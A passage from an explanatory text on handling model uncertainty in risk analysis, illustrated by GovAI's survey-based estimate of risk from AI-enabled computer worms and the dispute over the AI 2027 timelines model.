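For the network attack, the model with independent factors gives a 1 in 17,000 chance that L exceeds $62.5 million, and the model in which all five factors move together gives 7%. The average of the two probabilities is 3.5% with equal weights and 0.7% if the second model has a weight of 10%. Because the first model's probability is so small, the average is almost exactly the second model's weight multiplied by 7%.

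Bayes' rule can set the weights by multiplying each model's old weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights so they sum to 1. This works for weather forecasts, where outcomes arrive every day, but records of rare disasters usually contain too little information to change the weights much. Suppose one model gives a disaster a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and they start with equal weights. Ten years without a disaster change the weights from 50% each to 49.8% and 50.2%. The weights therefore still depend almost entirely on the analyst's original opinion of the two models.

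Enveloping avoids the need to weight the models. The analyst reports the lowest and highest results from any of them, here 1 in 17,000 to 7%, or draws a p-box around all their CDFs. Adding models can widen the envelope but never narrow it, and one poorly built model can set the upper limit. The envelope also misses the truth if every model is too high or every model is too low.

A discrepancy term allows for errors that all the models may share. The analyst writes

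truth = f(X) + δ

and gives δ a distribution based on how far similar models have missed in the past. For a quantity that varies by ratios, the correction multiplies f(X) instead. Abrahamsson cited evaluations in which models of hazardous gases were wrong by up to a factor of ten. If the network attack formula has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of ten, and its error is independent of the inputs, the 90% range for L widens from $0.145 million–$8.6 million to roughly $0.05 million–$24 million. Gas modellers can check their predictions in field trials. Someone modelling an unprecedented attack has no record of past errors, so the size of δ is another guess.

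Adding models helps less when they come from one community, whose members read the same papers, use the same catalogue of attacks and consult the same experts. If each of m models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the typical error to 32% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 71%. If every modeller has overlooked the bribed employee, a hundred models will all be wrong in the same way.

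Analysts can also compare the model's result with direct estimates of the overall risk, as Bates's survey allowed. These estimates may reflect routes that the model omits, but people who have just studied the model may repeat its assumptions.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) ran this check for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself from computer to computer. Their study covers worms that destroy or lock data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

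Both attacks used hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. These "elite exploits", as the study calls them, need no action by the victim, give the attacker deep control of the machine and work on widely used software. Halstead and Righetti asked how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits within three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

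Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each class, the chance of an attack, pi, is the probability that the class is capable of one multiplied by the probability that at least one member is willing. The expected damage from the first major attack in a year is

[1 − (1 − p1) × ... × (1 − p5)] × damage

Respondents estimated capability and willingness, while the authors set the damage at $1 billion to $150 billion. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 participants (13 forecasters with strong records and 8 cybersecurity experts). The second wave, that winter, had 17 participants, only 4 of whom were experts.

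According to the model, the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack. The first-wave respondents also estimated the risk directly. The table gives their median answers for 2026, with the baseline probabilities worked out from the reported increases:

| Direct estimate | Group | Without further AI progress | With the assumed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
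| Chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion | experts | about 12% | 41% |
| | forecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The direct estimates were of a roughly three- to fivefold increase in risk. Experts, forecasters and the authors generally agreed on the order of magnitude from the risk model, but they disagreed sharply about its parameters, especially how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. They also attributed the danger to different attackers. Similar totals can therefore hide disagreements that matter for policy, since a safeguard against amateurs may not stop a state.

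The agreement on dollar amounts is also not fully independent, because Halstead and Righetti used their own damage range, as they had in the risk model, to convert the chance of a $10 billion attack into expected damage. The resulting baselines were $2.4 billion a year for experts and about $1 billion for forecasters, close to the historical average of about $1 billion. Respondents supplied their own damage figures only for the total from all worms, and those baselines were about ten times the historical average.

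The paper calls the higher figures implausible because the largest attacks should account for most of the damage, and history doesn't show enough of them. This is reasonable, but the record since 2009 can't rule out rarer disasters. The median forecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. The risk model excludes such losses by capping damage at $150 billion.

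Replacing lognormal distributions with beta distributions typically changed the median damage by less than 20%, so the cap and other structural choices probably matter more. The model leaves out later copycat attacks, security improvements after a first attack, and the help AI would give defenders. Its formula also treats the five classes as independent, although one leaked exploit could equip several of them at once, as happened in 2017.

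The forecasts of when AI would reach the assumed level soon looked too late. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary (the results section gives 2032 and 2030). In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos meets their definition, since no version without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they say it is hard to rule out that such a version would. They now consider the forecasts conservative. This error doesn't undermine the survey's risk estimates, which assume that the ability already exists, but a company that relied on the dates would have prepared too late.

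### The AI 2027 timelines dispute

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. A timelines model supported the scenario by forecasting when AI could do AI researchers' work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as people. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated the time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that an AI completes with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon was growing exponentially.

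The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a typical first doubling time of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 months

However large n is, this never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in less than four years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the assumption of shrinking doubling times largely determined the result. The table compares it with a constant doubling time, for the two forecasters' different thresholds and for an absurdly low starting point. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours and leaves out the model's allowance for AI speeding up its own development.

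| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 17 years | 45 months |

The forecasters disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon required, but on the accelerating curve this changes the date by only eight months. When a reader ran the actual program with a start of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The program drew many inputs at random but fixed the 10% and the 15-minute start, so the published spread left out uncertainty about one of the most important numbers.

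titotal also ran the model backwards as a check. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3–30%. The historical data couldn't settle the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), made a similar point about curves that eventually level off, because their early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth.

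The forecasters accepted part of the criticism. Eli Lifland, one of them, had already released an update that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. In its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged important limitations and a few errors. With Lifland's inputs, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The group rejected most of the other objections and argued that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is a reason to build a model, but it doesn't justify the width of the range this one produced.

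In December 2025 the group replaced it with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that the new model has 33 parameters, and that one of them, which controls whether growth in the time horizon accelerates, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to examine, but it can still have the wrong form.

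Other work pointed to a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the fastest growth was already over. They offered this as a warning that forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. S-shaped fits are also fragile because, as titotal had pointed out, data can seldom show where such a curve will level off until growth has clearly passed its fastest point.
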